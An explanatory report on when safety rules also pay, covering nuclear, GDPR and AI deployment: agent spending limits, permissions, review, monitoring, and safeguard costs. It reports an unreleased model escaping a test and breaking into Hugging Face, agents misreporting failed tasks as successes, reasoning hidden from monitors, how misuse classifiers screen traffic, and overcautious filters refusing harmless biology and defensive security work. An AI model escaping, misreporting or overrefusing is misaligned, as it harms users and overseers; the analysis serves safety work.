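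According to Google's figures in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), changes written in Rust needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, calls this the biggest surprise of the project, and says earlier security improvements often meant slower software or delayed features.

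Google's surprise supports Porter and van der Linde's premise that companies don't know about all their profitable options. But Google, like the companies in Green Lights, found the return without a law requiring it to act.

The Android figures come from Google, the company that chose to switch to Rust, and they leave out the cost of training engineers and setting up the new language. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers, which is better than comparing different companies. However, nobody assigned the language at random, and teams may have picked Rust for newer parts of the system that were easier to write well. Rust's advantage in review time grew sharply between 2023 and 2024, so a company that judged the switch on its first year might have given it up. Vander Stoep tentatively attributes this growth to the team's increasing experience.

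The estimated safety benefit is so large that errors in the estimate hardly matter. Google found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release, compared with a historical rate of around 1,000 flaws per million lines of C and C++. One flaw is too few to give an exact rate, and people have had longer to look for mistakes in the older code. But even if the true rate in Rust were 100 times what this one flaw suggests, it would be 2% of the rate in C and C++.

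### When an accident stops production

In nuclear power, safety and profit may both depend on keeping the reactor running. From the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. A utility with regulated prices could recover most of its costs from customers, but the new owners earned the market price for their electricity and lost that income whenever a reactor stopped. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 more than its running costs for each megawatt-hour, a day's shutdown costs its owner $720,000.

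When some utilities sold their nuclear reactors, critics feared that profit-seeking owners would cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at those that utilities kept. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The sold reactors also generated more electricity.

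The improvement may be smaller than this suggests. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods in this research. They found that the sales had a much smaller and less statistically significant effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, and that the effect became insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal, in *Comment*, so the size of the improvement remains in dispute. But neither side found that the profit motive had made the reactors less safe.

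Hausman thinks the effect relies heavily on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, so it is not a reason to supervise nuclear operators less. If the regulator lacked that power, an owner could keep a dangerous reactor running as long as it still produced electricity. Because the regulator can close the plant, a danger to the public is also a financial risk to the owner, who therefore gains more from keeping the plant safe. But an owner who expects to close a plant soon has less future income to protect and may skip repairs.

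The data also cover only fairly ordinary events. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer of them have a lower risk of disaster, but nobody can measure that risk directly. The law limits how much an operator must pay after a catastrophe, so lost electricity sales give the operator too little reason to prevent one.

### Data protection and innovation

Digital rules have a shorter record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations use personal data. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) used a long-running survey of German companies to examine how the GDPR affected their new products.

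Almost every company in Germany holds some personal data, so the researchers had no unregulated group for comparison. Instead, they used data from 2011 to 2020 to compare companies whose managers said data protection rules had affected innovation there, for better or worse, with similar companies whose managers reported no effect.

The GDPR had no significant effect on the total output of innovation, but it shifted that output toward incremental innovations. The share of sales from incremental innovations, such as improvements to existing products, rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radical innovations, which are new to the market, fell by 0.9 points.

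Blind and colleagues think the GDPR forced companies to organise their data more thoroughly than they would have chosen to, and that this helped them improve their existing products. This is close to the process Porter and van der Linde described. But complying also took money and staff that would have gone into new products. The data end in 2020, which is too early to tell whether the loss of radical innovation did lasting harm.

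In *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, a summary by ZEW, the German research institute that runs the survey, 35% of companies said the GDPR had made innovation harder and 5% said easier. In finance and insurance, the figures were 59% and 11%. ZEW also reports an earlier version of the sales estimates, which showed the same shift away from radical innovation even among companies that thought the GDPR had helped them.

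A company can sell more new or improved products and still make less profit, because compliance can cost more than the extra sales bring in. Blind and colleagues also review studies that measured profits directly. Chen and colleagues, and separately Koski and Valmari, found that small companies exposed to the GDPR lost turnover and, to a greater extent, profit, while large ones did not. Peukert and colleagues studied more than 100,000 websites and found that most cut back their use of outside web-technology suppliers, and that the largest suppliers then held more of the market. So the GDPR does not seem to have paid for itself at the typical small company, at least in its early years. None of these studies put a value on the privacy the GDPR was meant to protect, so they can't show whether it was worth its cost overall.

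### Conditions for a digital rule to pay

Meyers and de Streel found very little research on whether the Porter hypothesis applies to digital rules. They think such rules are more likely than environmental ones to cost more than they bring in, but they also describe when the rules might bring in more than they cost. Their project had support or input from Amazon, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are subject to EU digital rules, and from public bodies including the Dutch, Italian and Irish regulators. CERRE says these organisations are not responsible for the paper's contents. Meyers and de Streel prefer flexible rules, which would suit the three companies, but they also advise readers to be critical when large established companies argue for deregulation and smaller ones oppose it.

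The first condition is a demonstrated market failure. Like Palmer and colleagues, Meyers and de Streel assume that companies already have good reason to adopt profitable innovations. A rule can help where something prevents this, such as a dominant company that blocks new products, or investments that make sense only if other companies invest too. For example, few people buy electric cars until there are charging stations, which few companies build until there are electric cars to use them. While the United States let several mobile phone standards compete, the EU required a common one, GSM, which gave the equipment makers Nokia and Ericsson a market large enough to justify their investment.

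Companies must also have something better to switch to. Meyers and de Streel argue that carbon prices led to innovation because renewable energy and electric alternatives were already emerging. Without those alternatives, a carbon price would have been mainly a tax. A government restriction on foreign cloud computing would also act mainly as a tax if domestic suppliers could not yet offer anything comparable.

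Tests of the Porter hypothesis have often found that stricter rules bring more innovation up to a point and less beyond it. A very lax rule creates paperwork without giving companies a reason to redesign their products, while a very strict one may make them leave the market. The right level is easier to find for pollution, where a regulator can measure tonnes of carbon and adjust the price, than for privacy or fundamental rights, which have no similar unit.

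Companies need time to adapt, but a long delay gives them time to lobby against the rule instead. Meyers and de Streel give the example of carmakers who cheated on emissions tests during the long approach to the EU's ban on combustion engines, but this doesn't work because the cheating came to light in 2015, eight years before the EU adopted the ban. Their concern about the EU's AI Act is more convincing. The EU delayed parts of it because industry had not finished writing the technical standards, and companies might now expect to postpone future rules by working slowly.

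Finally, like Porter and van der Linde, they want rules that set goals and leave the method open, but they would add official guidance as a safe harbour. A company that follows the guidance would know it complies, and one that prefers another method could still show that it meets the goal. They think EU regulators too often treat such guidance as the only acceptable method.

Even when a rule creates profitable products, foreign companies may be the ones that sell them. EU lawmakers hoped the GDPR would build a European privacy technology industry, but the United States now leads that industry. Meyers and de Streel attribute the US lead largely to investors who accept more risk and to labour laws that make it cheaper to close a failed project.

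## Which ways of running AI systems are both cheaper and safer?

Deployers have a reason to look for savings even when no rule requires it, because they pay for the work their AI systems do. Providers usually charge for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, that a model reads or writes. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a company database. On each turn, an agent rereads the record of the task so far, then picks a step and takes it, so a long task gets more expensive as it goes on.

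Some of this spending achieves nothing. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 software repairs four times. The most expensive run of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but success rates levelled off at middling cost. In the expensive runs, agents more often opened and edited the same file repeatedly. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the cost of a coding run (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the length of tool outputs explained 4%. Cutting useless turns therefore saves the deployer money, and it also gives the agent fewer chances to do damage.

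### An inventory of AI tools

A company can't control AI tools it doesn't know about. An inventory lists the tools that employees and software use, what data each can reach, and what each costs. It can save money by revealing duplicate subscriptions and forgotten agents. It can also reduce the risk that confidential data ends up in an unapproved tool, or that an old agent keeps its database access after its project ends.

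The evidence that AI security tools save money is weak. Alspach (September 2026) reported in *How Cybersecurity Can Help Rein In Surging AI Token Costs* that these tools also show companies what they are spending on AI. Rocky Giglio, who founded the consultancy Cloud Security Pros, said he had told customers that controls could save them $100,000 a month. Presidio, an IT services company, has built a platform that shows spending by user, and Microsoft promotes a similar feature in its new security system. All three sell such tools or services, and none gave a customer's bills from before and after.

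Their claim is still plausible, because some AI bills are very large. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) mentions one employee who spent over $150,000 on tokens in a month, and a cap of $1,500 per employee per month at Uber. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T have introduced caps too. At companies like these, a list of who spends what could easily save more money than it costs to make.

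But a company that makes the list to save money will look first at the expensive tools, which may not be the dangerous ones. It could miss a free chatbot into which an employee pastes patients' records.

### Limits on spending and steps

Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month. Of these, 9,900 cost $0.50 each, and the other 100 run away and cost $40 each. The total bill is $8,950, of which the runaways account for $4,000. A limit of $5 per task cuts the cost of the runaways to $500 and the bill to $5,450, a saving of $3,500. If some of the runaways would have eventually produced legitimate work worth $1,000 in total, the net saving is $2,500.

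A tighter limit isn't necessarily better. Lowering it from $5 to $1 would save at most another $400 on the runaways, so the change would lose money if it stopped more than $400 worth of additional useful work.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed runaways from 2023 to 2026, in which agents overran their budgets. All come from the public issue trackers of open-source projects. The worst cost its user about $2,150. In a wider catalogue that also included missing features, the most common problem was an agent retrying the same failed step. The catalogue shows that runaways recur across many projects, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen because Khan searched for complaints about cost. The 1% in the example above is an assumption.

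A spending limit works best if the software checks it before each request to the model, since a check afterwards can only detect overspending. The limit also has to hold when several agents share a budget, because two agents that both see $1 remaining may both spend it. In Khan's tests, agents overspent in all 30 trials with a carelessly written counter, but never with one that let only one agent draw on the budget at a time. Four lines of code were enough for an agent working alone.

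Some companies still don't limit their AI agents' spending, even though doing so is cheap. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 companies in which 30% relied on their platform's built-in caps, 25% had built their own controls, and 21% only read the logs afterwards. Large companies did little better than small ones. The survey is small and the respondents were already working with agents, but the results fit Porter and van der Linde's view that companies overlook easy savings.

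Limits on an agent's turns or tokens can also stop good work, and lower limits stop more of it. *Aegis* (2025) gave agents 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task. The researchers had checked that this was enough to solve every task, but running out still accounted for 45% of failures in a set of retail tasks and 83% in a set of customer-management tasks. A company can set a better limit by trying the task first. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), one trial run costing eleven cents reduced the typical error in predicting a new coding task's cost under other instructions and settings from 161% to 36%. Asking the agent for an estimate is less reliable, since Bai and colleagues found that models consistently underestimated their own use.

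Another approach is to stop an agent when its work seems finished. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, found that one model typically ran 18 more commands after its repair first passed its own tests. This extra work made up 42% or 66% of the cost of those runs, depending on the software around the model. They tested a rule that stops the agent once the same repair has passed twice. In 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 23% and the success rate by one percentage point, though the true loss in success rate could have been more than two points.

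The loss from stopping early is the product of three figures: the share of runs the rule stops, the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its repair, and the net share of those changed repairs that the changes would have corrected rather than broken. Suppose the rule stops 70% of runs, the agent would have changed its repair in 40% of those, and the changes would have corrected ten more repairs per hundred than they broke. Stopping early then loses 2.8 successful repairs per hundred runs (70% × 40% × 10%). A company can get the first two figures from its own logs, but needs reliable tests for the third. With one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, later changes broke more repairs than they corrected, so stopping early saved money and improved the results.

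*EET* (2026) used records of earlier repairs to decide when an agent should stop early, which cut costs by 55% for one agent and 19% for another. Both agents also solved more tasks than before, one slightly and the other substantially, so the records probably helped with the repairs as well as with deciding when to stop.

A limit on attempts can stop companies from repeatedly retrying failed tasks. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used records of a coding agent to estimate the effect of restarting failed tasks from scratch. Raising the limit from one attempt to four increased the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0%, but the cost per completed task rose from about $0.70 to $1.32. Easy tasks tend to succeed first, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Each additional completion cost about $5, which may be worth paying to fix a serious bug but not to format a spreadsheet.

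All these limits improve safety by reducing the number of actions an agent takes when it is stuck in a loop, such as emailing the same customer over and over. But a spending limit doesn't protect against harm that costs little to cause, since deleting a database may take one step and cost a few cents. It can also cause problems if it stops an agent between two steps that belong together, such as refunding an order and cancelling the delivery. A company can avoid some of these problems with the graduated limits that *SPOQ* (2026) recommends, which warn at 80% of the budget, slow the agent at 90% and halt it at 100%.

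### Minimal permissions

A company can prevent harmful actions that cost little to run by limiting what an agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the access its task requires. An agent that answers questions about orders may need to read the order database but not to issue refunds. If it can't issue refunds, someone who hides instructions in an email it reads can't trick it into paying one.

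According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream systems give an agent every connected tool for the whole session and describe all of them in its prompt. This is convenient, but each description adds tokens that the operator pays for. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports two runs that happened to load 40 and 90 tools. The run with 90 tools used 40,000 more tokens in the first turn, or about 800 for each extra tool.

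At $2 per million tokens, those 40,000 tokens cost $0.08 on the first turn. On later turns, the provider can reuse text it has already processed and charge about a tenth of the price, so the descriptions cost $0.008 a turn. Over 50 turns, the unneeded tools add about $0.47 to the task.

This saving comes only from removing the tool descriptions from the prompt. If the company leaves them in and blocks the tool when the agent tries to use it, the agent is just as safe but no cheaper to run, and it may waste turns trying.

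Tighter control can increase costs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that adjust an agent's permissions at every step, and others that restrict details such as the recipient or amount of a payment. Changing the list of tools partway through a task can lose the discount on reused text, because text can normally be reused only up to the first change. Detailed controls may also refuse legitimate actions, delay the work or interrupt users with requests for approval. The paper recommends measuring these drawbacks alongside the attacks prevented.

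Removing unneeded tools before a task begins is therefore likely to both cut costs and improve safety. Checking every payment and every recipient is more likely to cost the company money, and much of the benefit goes to people whose data or money the agent could otherwise mishandle.

### Smaller models for narrow tasks

Small models are cheaper because they need less computation per token. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) puts the saving at a factor of 5 to 40 on the narrow, repetitive steps that agents break their work into. But most small models fail at these steps without further training. The paper proposes developing the task on a larger model, recording that model's decisions and training a small model to imitate them.

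The paper tested this on software that schedules home-care workers and must decide whether each worker is safe to assign to each shift. The small trained model matched 91.3% of the recorded decisions. The original model, rerun on the same cases, gave the same decision only 72.7% of the time, so the paper suggests that the small model may be more consistent. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the original model gives its usual answer 84% of the time, two runs will agree about 73% of the time, and even a model that always gave that usual answer would match only about 84% of the records. The two tests probably differed in some way. Even if the small model is more consistent, it may repeatedly make the same mistakes about which workers are safe to assign.

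In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis and Chatzigeorgiou (2026) tested small models on the five jobs an AI system does when it runs a home, such as interpreting a request or writing code to control a device. Using the best small model for each job, all on local hardware, gave 91.8% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for models hosted by a provider. The local models were clearly worse only at writing code. They had no charge per request, though the owner still pays for the hardware and electricity.

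Over 10,000 requests, the lower accuracy means 360 more errors. If the hosted models would have cost $100 for those requests, switching to local models saves money only if each additional error costs less than about $0.28. The cost may be that low when a lamp stays off, but not when a front door stays unlocked.

The average also hides some bad behaviour. One small model tried to operate a device in 87.2% of cases where the home didn't have the one requested, and another refused every request it received. Size didn't reliably predict performance, and one model was worse at controlling devices than a version half as large. A company that wants the saving without the risk has to test each model on each job. It can also use ordinary software to check that a device exists before the model operates it.

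### Testing and staged release

An agent needs to be tested on the same task more than once, because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Testers also need to check the company's records, because many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to those records, and someone who read only the agent's closing message could take them for successes.

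After testing, a company can release a new version in stages. Suppose it handles 1,000 customer requests a day, and the new version mishandles a tenth of those it receives. If everyone gets the new version and staff take three days to notice, 300 requests go wrong. If only 5% of requests go to the new version at first, 15 go wrong. Automatic rollback, which restores the old version when errors exceed a set level, can shorten the three days.

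However, a small first stage makes rare faults harder to find. At 50 requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 appears about once every 20 days, by which time the company has probably released the new version to everyone. Rolling back the software also doesn't undo a payment or an email that the agent has already sent.

There is little published evidence on how much staged release and rollback save in AI systems, but *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gives a reason to expect some benefit. Companies write their prompts and tests around a particular model's behaviour, and a newer model can break them, so some teams keep the old model running beside the new one. Slater-Robins (2026), in *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, cites David Menninger, an analyst at the research firm ISG, who thinks the biggest cost of AI controls at many companies has been adding them late.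 This suggests that companies that need testing anyway should build it in from the start.

Unlike a spending limit, testing makes the monthly bill larger, and it repays the company only through avoided losses.

### Removing human review

Many deployers could save the most money by no longer checking the AI's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, compared models with experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361. GPT-5's attempts cost less than a dollar each, but an expert took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, at a cost of $86.

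| How the company uses GPT-5 | Cost compared with an expert working alone |
|---|---|
| Accept every attempt unchecked | 474 times cheaper |
| Review one attempt, redo the task by hand if it falls short | 1.18 times cheaper |
| Review repeated attempts, redo by hand only if all fall short | 1.63 times cheaper |

With the older and weaker GPT-4o, reviewing and redoing made the work more expensive than not using AI. Models have improved greatly since these tests, so experts would now have less to redo. Even if a model never made a mistake, the $86 review would still limit the saving to about three quarters of the expert's cost. As models improve, review becomes nearly all of the remaining cost, which makes skipping it more tempting.

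The comparison leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When other experts examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human, they rated roughly 3% of its failures as dangerous or seriously harmful, such as a wrong diagnosis. If review caught one such mistake in every 50 tasks, the company would spend $4,300 on review for each mistake caught. If each mistake would cost the company $2,000 and a patient $50,000, review would be worthwhile for society, but the company would save money by skipping it.

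Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when checking pays. Let *k* be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *r* the minutes needed to fix it immediately, and *L* the minutes it costs if nobody notices. In this model, checking is worthwhile as long as the AI's error rate is above

*k* / (*L* − *r*).

If checking an AI's output takes 5 minutes, fixing an error takes 10, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, checking saves time on average when more than about 0.85% of outputs contain an error.

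The threshold rises if the company counts only its own losses, which is the incentive gap described earlier. If someone else bears 540 of the 600 minutes, *L* is only 60 for the company and the threshold is 10%. The company would then stop checking an AI that made an error in one of every twelve drafts.

A company can also skip review by mistake because it trusts the AI too much. With the same numbers as before, a reviewer who thinks a fairly unreliable AI is ten times better than it is spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task. The additional errors outweigh this saving, so the total loss is about 33 minutes. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine financial figures. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. When it was given the correct error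 rate, none did. People may behave differently from the one AI model tested, but they can also save time by skipping checks.

A company must check many drafts before it can safely stop reviewing an AI's work. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Making checks quicker is usually a better way to save money, for example by having the AI link each figure to its source. In Lijo's model, this reduces both the errors that get through and the total work time.

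### Using a model that fails more often

A cheap model can end up costing more than an expensive one if someone has to check its work. *ARE-bench* (2026) tested models on research tasks from real working sessions and recorded what each run cost. The last two columns below show the cost divided by the success rate, first without checking and then with an assumed $5 of a person's time to check each run.

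| Model | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success, unchecked | Cost per success, with $5 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.20 | 31% | $0.65 | $16.95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.53 | 40% | $1.34 | $13.98 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | $2.17 | 66% | $3.28 | $10.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.69 | 57% | $10.00 | $18.79 |

When no one checks the work, the cheapest model has by far the lowest cost per success. When each check costs $5, it costs over 50% more per success than GPT-6.1-Sol, because people spend most of their time checking failures. GPT-6.1-Sol has the lowest cost per success once a check costs more than about $1.90. The most expensive model is poor value in either case, so a higher price doesn't guarantee more reliable work.

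Companies that pay experts to supervise their agents seem willing to pay for stronger models too. *Measuring Agents in Production* examined 20 deployments and found that 17 relied on leading proprietary models. Teams said the running costs were negligible compared with the wages of doctors or senior engineers. Using a cheap model is more dangerous where nobody checks its work. If a company uses the cheapest model to answer benefit claims and learns of errors only when claimants complain, it will see the savings but miss most of the errors.

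Failed runs can be expensive, apart from any harm they cause. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of turning advanced mathematics into a form that computers can check, unsuccessful runs used 62% of the $125,606 spent and cost about $57 each, compared with $28 for successful ones. The test deliberately included very hard problems, so ordinary business tasks should waste less. Even so, a company that compares models by their price per token can miss most of the cost of failed runs.

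### Skipping monitoring

Monitoring costs money for storage, software and the staff who respond to warnings. In the survey Plumb reported, companies were investing more in monitoring and debugging their AI agents than in any other part of the systems that run them. The survey doesn't show what the monitoring cost or saved. Slater-Robins expects AI controls as a whole to cost less than tokens and licences.

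Monitoring may also help a company track its spending, so part of the monitoring is likely to pay for itself, but the rest may not. A runaway agent produces an unusually large bill, but refunding the wrong customer uses about as many tokens as refunding the right one. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the agent's actions with what the customer wanted. When the people harmed are outsiders who don't complain to the company, this extra monitoring appears in the accounts only as a cost.

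### Shortening or hiding a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. People or other software can read this reasoning to find out how a model reached a wrong answer, or to notice that the model is planning something it shouldn't. The reasoning is imperfect evidence because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. It also takes time to produce and the customer pays for it, so *Thinking Without Words* (2026) and other research aim to replace it with shorter steps that people can't read.

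*OneLatent* (2026) shortened a model's output more than 80-fold on two sets of logic problems, but reports that this makes the system harder to debug and interpret. An agent's bill wouldn't necessarily fall as much, because most of it is for text the agent reads. If written reasoning accounts for a tenth of the bill, removing all of the reasoning saves no more than 10%. Yang and colleagues also tried telling coding agents to write more tersely, and list this among the methods that failed.

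If a provider lets its model reason at length but hides the text from the deployer, the model still has to generate it. Khan notes that providers bill for these hidden tokens, and that limiting the length of the visible answer doesn't control them. The deployer therefore pays for reasoning it can't check and has a harder time predicting the bill.

Researchers can sometimes recover reasoning that a model hasn't written in words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found and verified such reasoning for most correct answers, but only for a minority of wrong ones, which are the answers a reviewer most needs to understand.

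## How much do AI safeguards cost?

Deployers can often save money by limiting what an agent spends or which tools it loads. Providers have fewer such savings to find, because most of their safeguards add something to a model, such as a filter that scans its conversations or extra training to refuse harmful requests. These safeguards can require more computing, make the model refuse harmless requests, or reduce its ability, and one that has little effect on one of these may have a large effect on another.

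### The price of a misuse filter

Anthropic has published unusually detailed cost figures for the classifiers on its Claude models. These smaller AI systems read conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

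Adding 23.7% to computing costs is a heavy expense for a business. If a provider charges $100 for work that costs it $60 in computing, the filter adds about $14 to that cost and cuts the margin from $40 to about $26.

In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers described a much cheaper version. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (earlier filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
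|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters, which read requests and answers separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One costly filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a costly one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Almost free check, then a costly filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold cut in computing cost, compares the last design with the second. Compared with the earlier filters, the cut is about 29-fold. If those filters added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new design adds about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. The same filter would add a larger percentage to a cheaper model, about 5% if the model costs a fifth as much to run.

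Refusals fell much less than computing costs did. In the paper's own comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the earlier filters to 0.05% with the new ones. Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop compares the new rate with the 0.38% from the small 2025 sample. The two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

### Why the cost fell

The two cheapest designs both check conversations in two stages. A first check reads everything and passes a share *f* of it to a second, more accurate check. If the first check costs *c*₁ per conversation and the second costs *c*₂, the average cost is

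*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

In the third design, the first check costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. In the last design, the first check costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5%. A second check that costs 64 on the table's scale reproduces both results:

- Cheap filter first: 21.3 + 10% × 64 = 27.7
- Almost free check first: 0 + 5.5% × 64 = 3.5

The single filter in the second design cost 150. By this calculation, a newer model and better software cut the cost of the accurate check from 150 to 64, screening with a cheap filter cut the average cost to about 28, and replacing that filter with an almost free check cut it to 3.5. These steps are approximate, since Cunningham and colleagues put the first reduction at threefold and here it is 2.3-fold.

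A linear probe can check conversations for harm almost for free. A model computes a large set of internal numbers for each token it reads or writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from examples and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the conversation looks. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate filter would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

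Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because it doesn't refuse anyone. Out of a million exchanges, the probe sends 55,000 to the second check, and the system refuses 500. If the system refused everything the probe flagged, refusals would be 110 times as common. Misses are more serious, because a harmful exchange that the probe lets through never reaches the second check. Engineers therefore have to set the probe to err toward flagging, which raises *f* and the cost.

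These figures leave out the cost of developing the filter. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the final system, for example, and a provider has to pay for such work no matter how few customers it has. If development cost $5 million a year, it would add 0.5% to the costs of a provider that spends $1 billion on computing, but 50% to the costs of one that spends $10 million.

### Refusals of harmless requests

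A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. If 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among them, 5% of those requests would be refused.

The rate can also be far higher when a provider is less sure what is dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for the general public, with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that helpful and harmful biology can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's alternative to a broad filter was to delay the release by weeks or months.

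Users complained that Claude Fable 5's biology filter blocked harmless requests and stopped some sessions mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

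Agents give a filter more chances to make a mistake. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. If each exchange had a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a session of 200 exchanges would have about a 10% chance of at least one. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but they probably cluster, so most customers would see none and a security researcher might see several a day.

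Anthropic later sold one model with two levels of safeguards, which allows a more direct measurement of their effect on performance. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computing tasks. The stricter safeguards therefore seem to prevent the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. Some of the difference may be chance, since results on a related test had a standard error of about four points.

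The same release cut the cybersecurity filter's interventions per session by about 60%, partly because Anthropic now let Fable users search for software vulnerabilities. A fall in refusals therefore does not always mean that a filter has become more accurate.

Refusals can reduce a provider's sales. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between providers' models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several providers, but Anthropic took the complaints seriously enough to change its product.

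### When refusals slow defenders

Models are especially likely to refuse people who defend computer systems, because defenders work with the same material as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from an authorised cyber defence competition. Models refused legitimate requests 2.72 times as often when the wording included security-sensitive terms. Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. A model cannot verify such a statement, and an attacker could type it too. A provider can check customers before giving them access, as Anthropic does for Mythos, but must pay for the vetting.

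Bianco (2026) made this complaint on behalf of security teams in *The safety penalty*, an August article for Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. The main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model with fewer restrictions that anyone can download, though Bianco doesn't say how much. Hugging Face had more experience with such models than most companies do.

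A refusal like this harms people other than the provider and its customer, because a slow response to a break-in endangers anyone whose data the customer holds. In the adoption test, these losses count against the safeguard. If attackers can already use an unrestricted model that is almost as good, the provider has turned away a customer's work for only a small reduction in risk. This argument is weaker for biology, where Anthropic found in tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere.

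### Ability lost in safety training

Providers also train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests, which can take very little computing. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, one that had already been trained to write out its reasoning, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals. This took ten minutes on eight processors. They tested the model on mathematics and science before and after the refusal training.

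| Stage of training | Correct answers | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long, reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Short refusals made the model almost harmless, but also less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. A provider could hardly sell it as a reasoning model.

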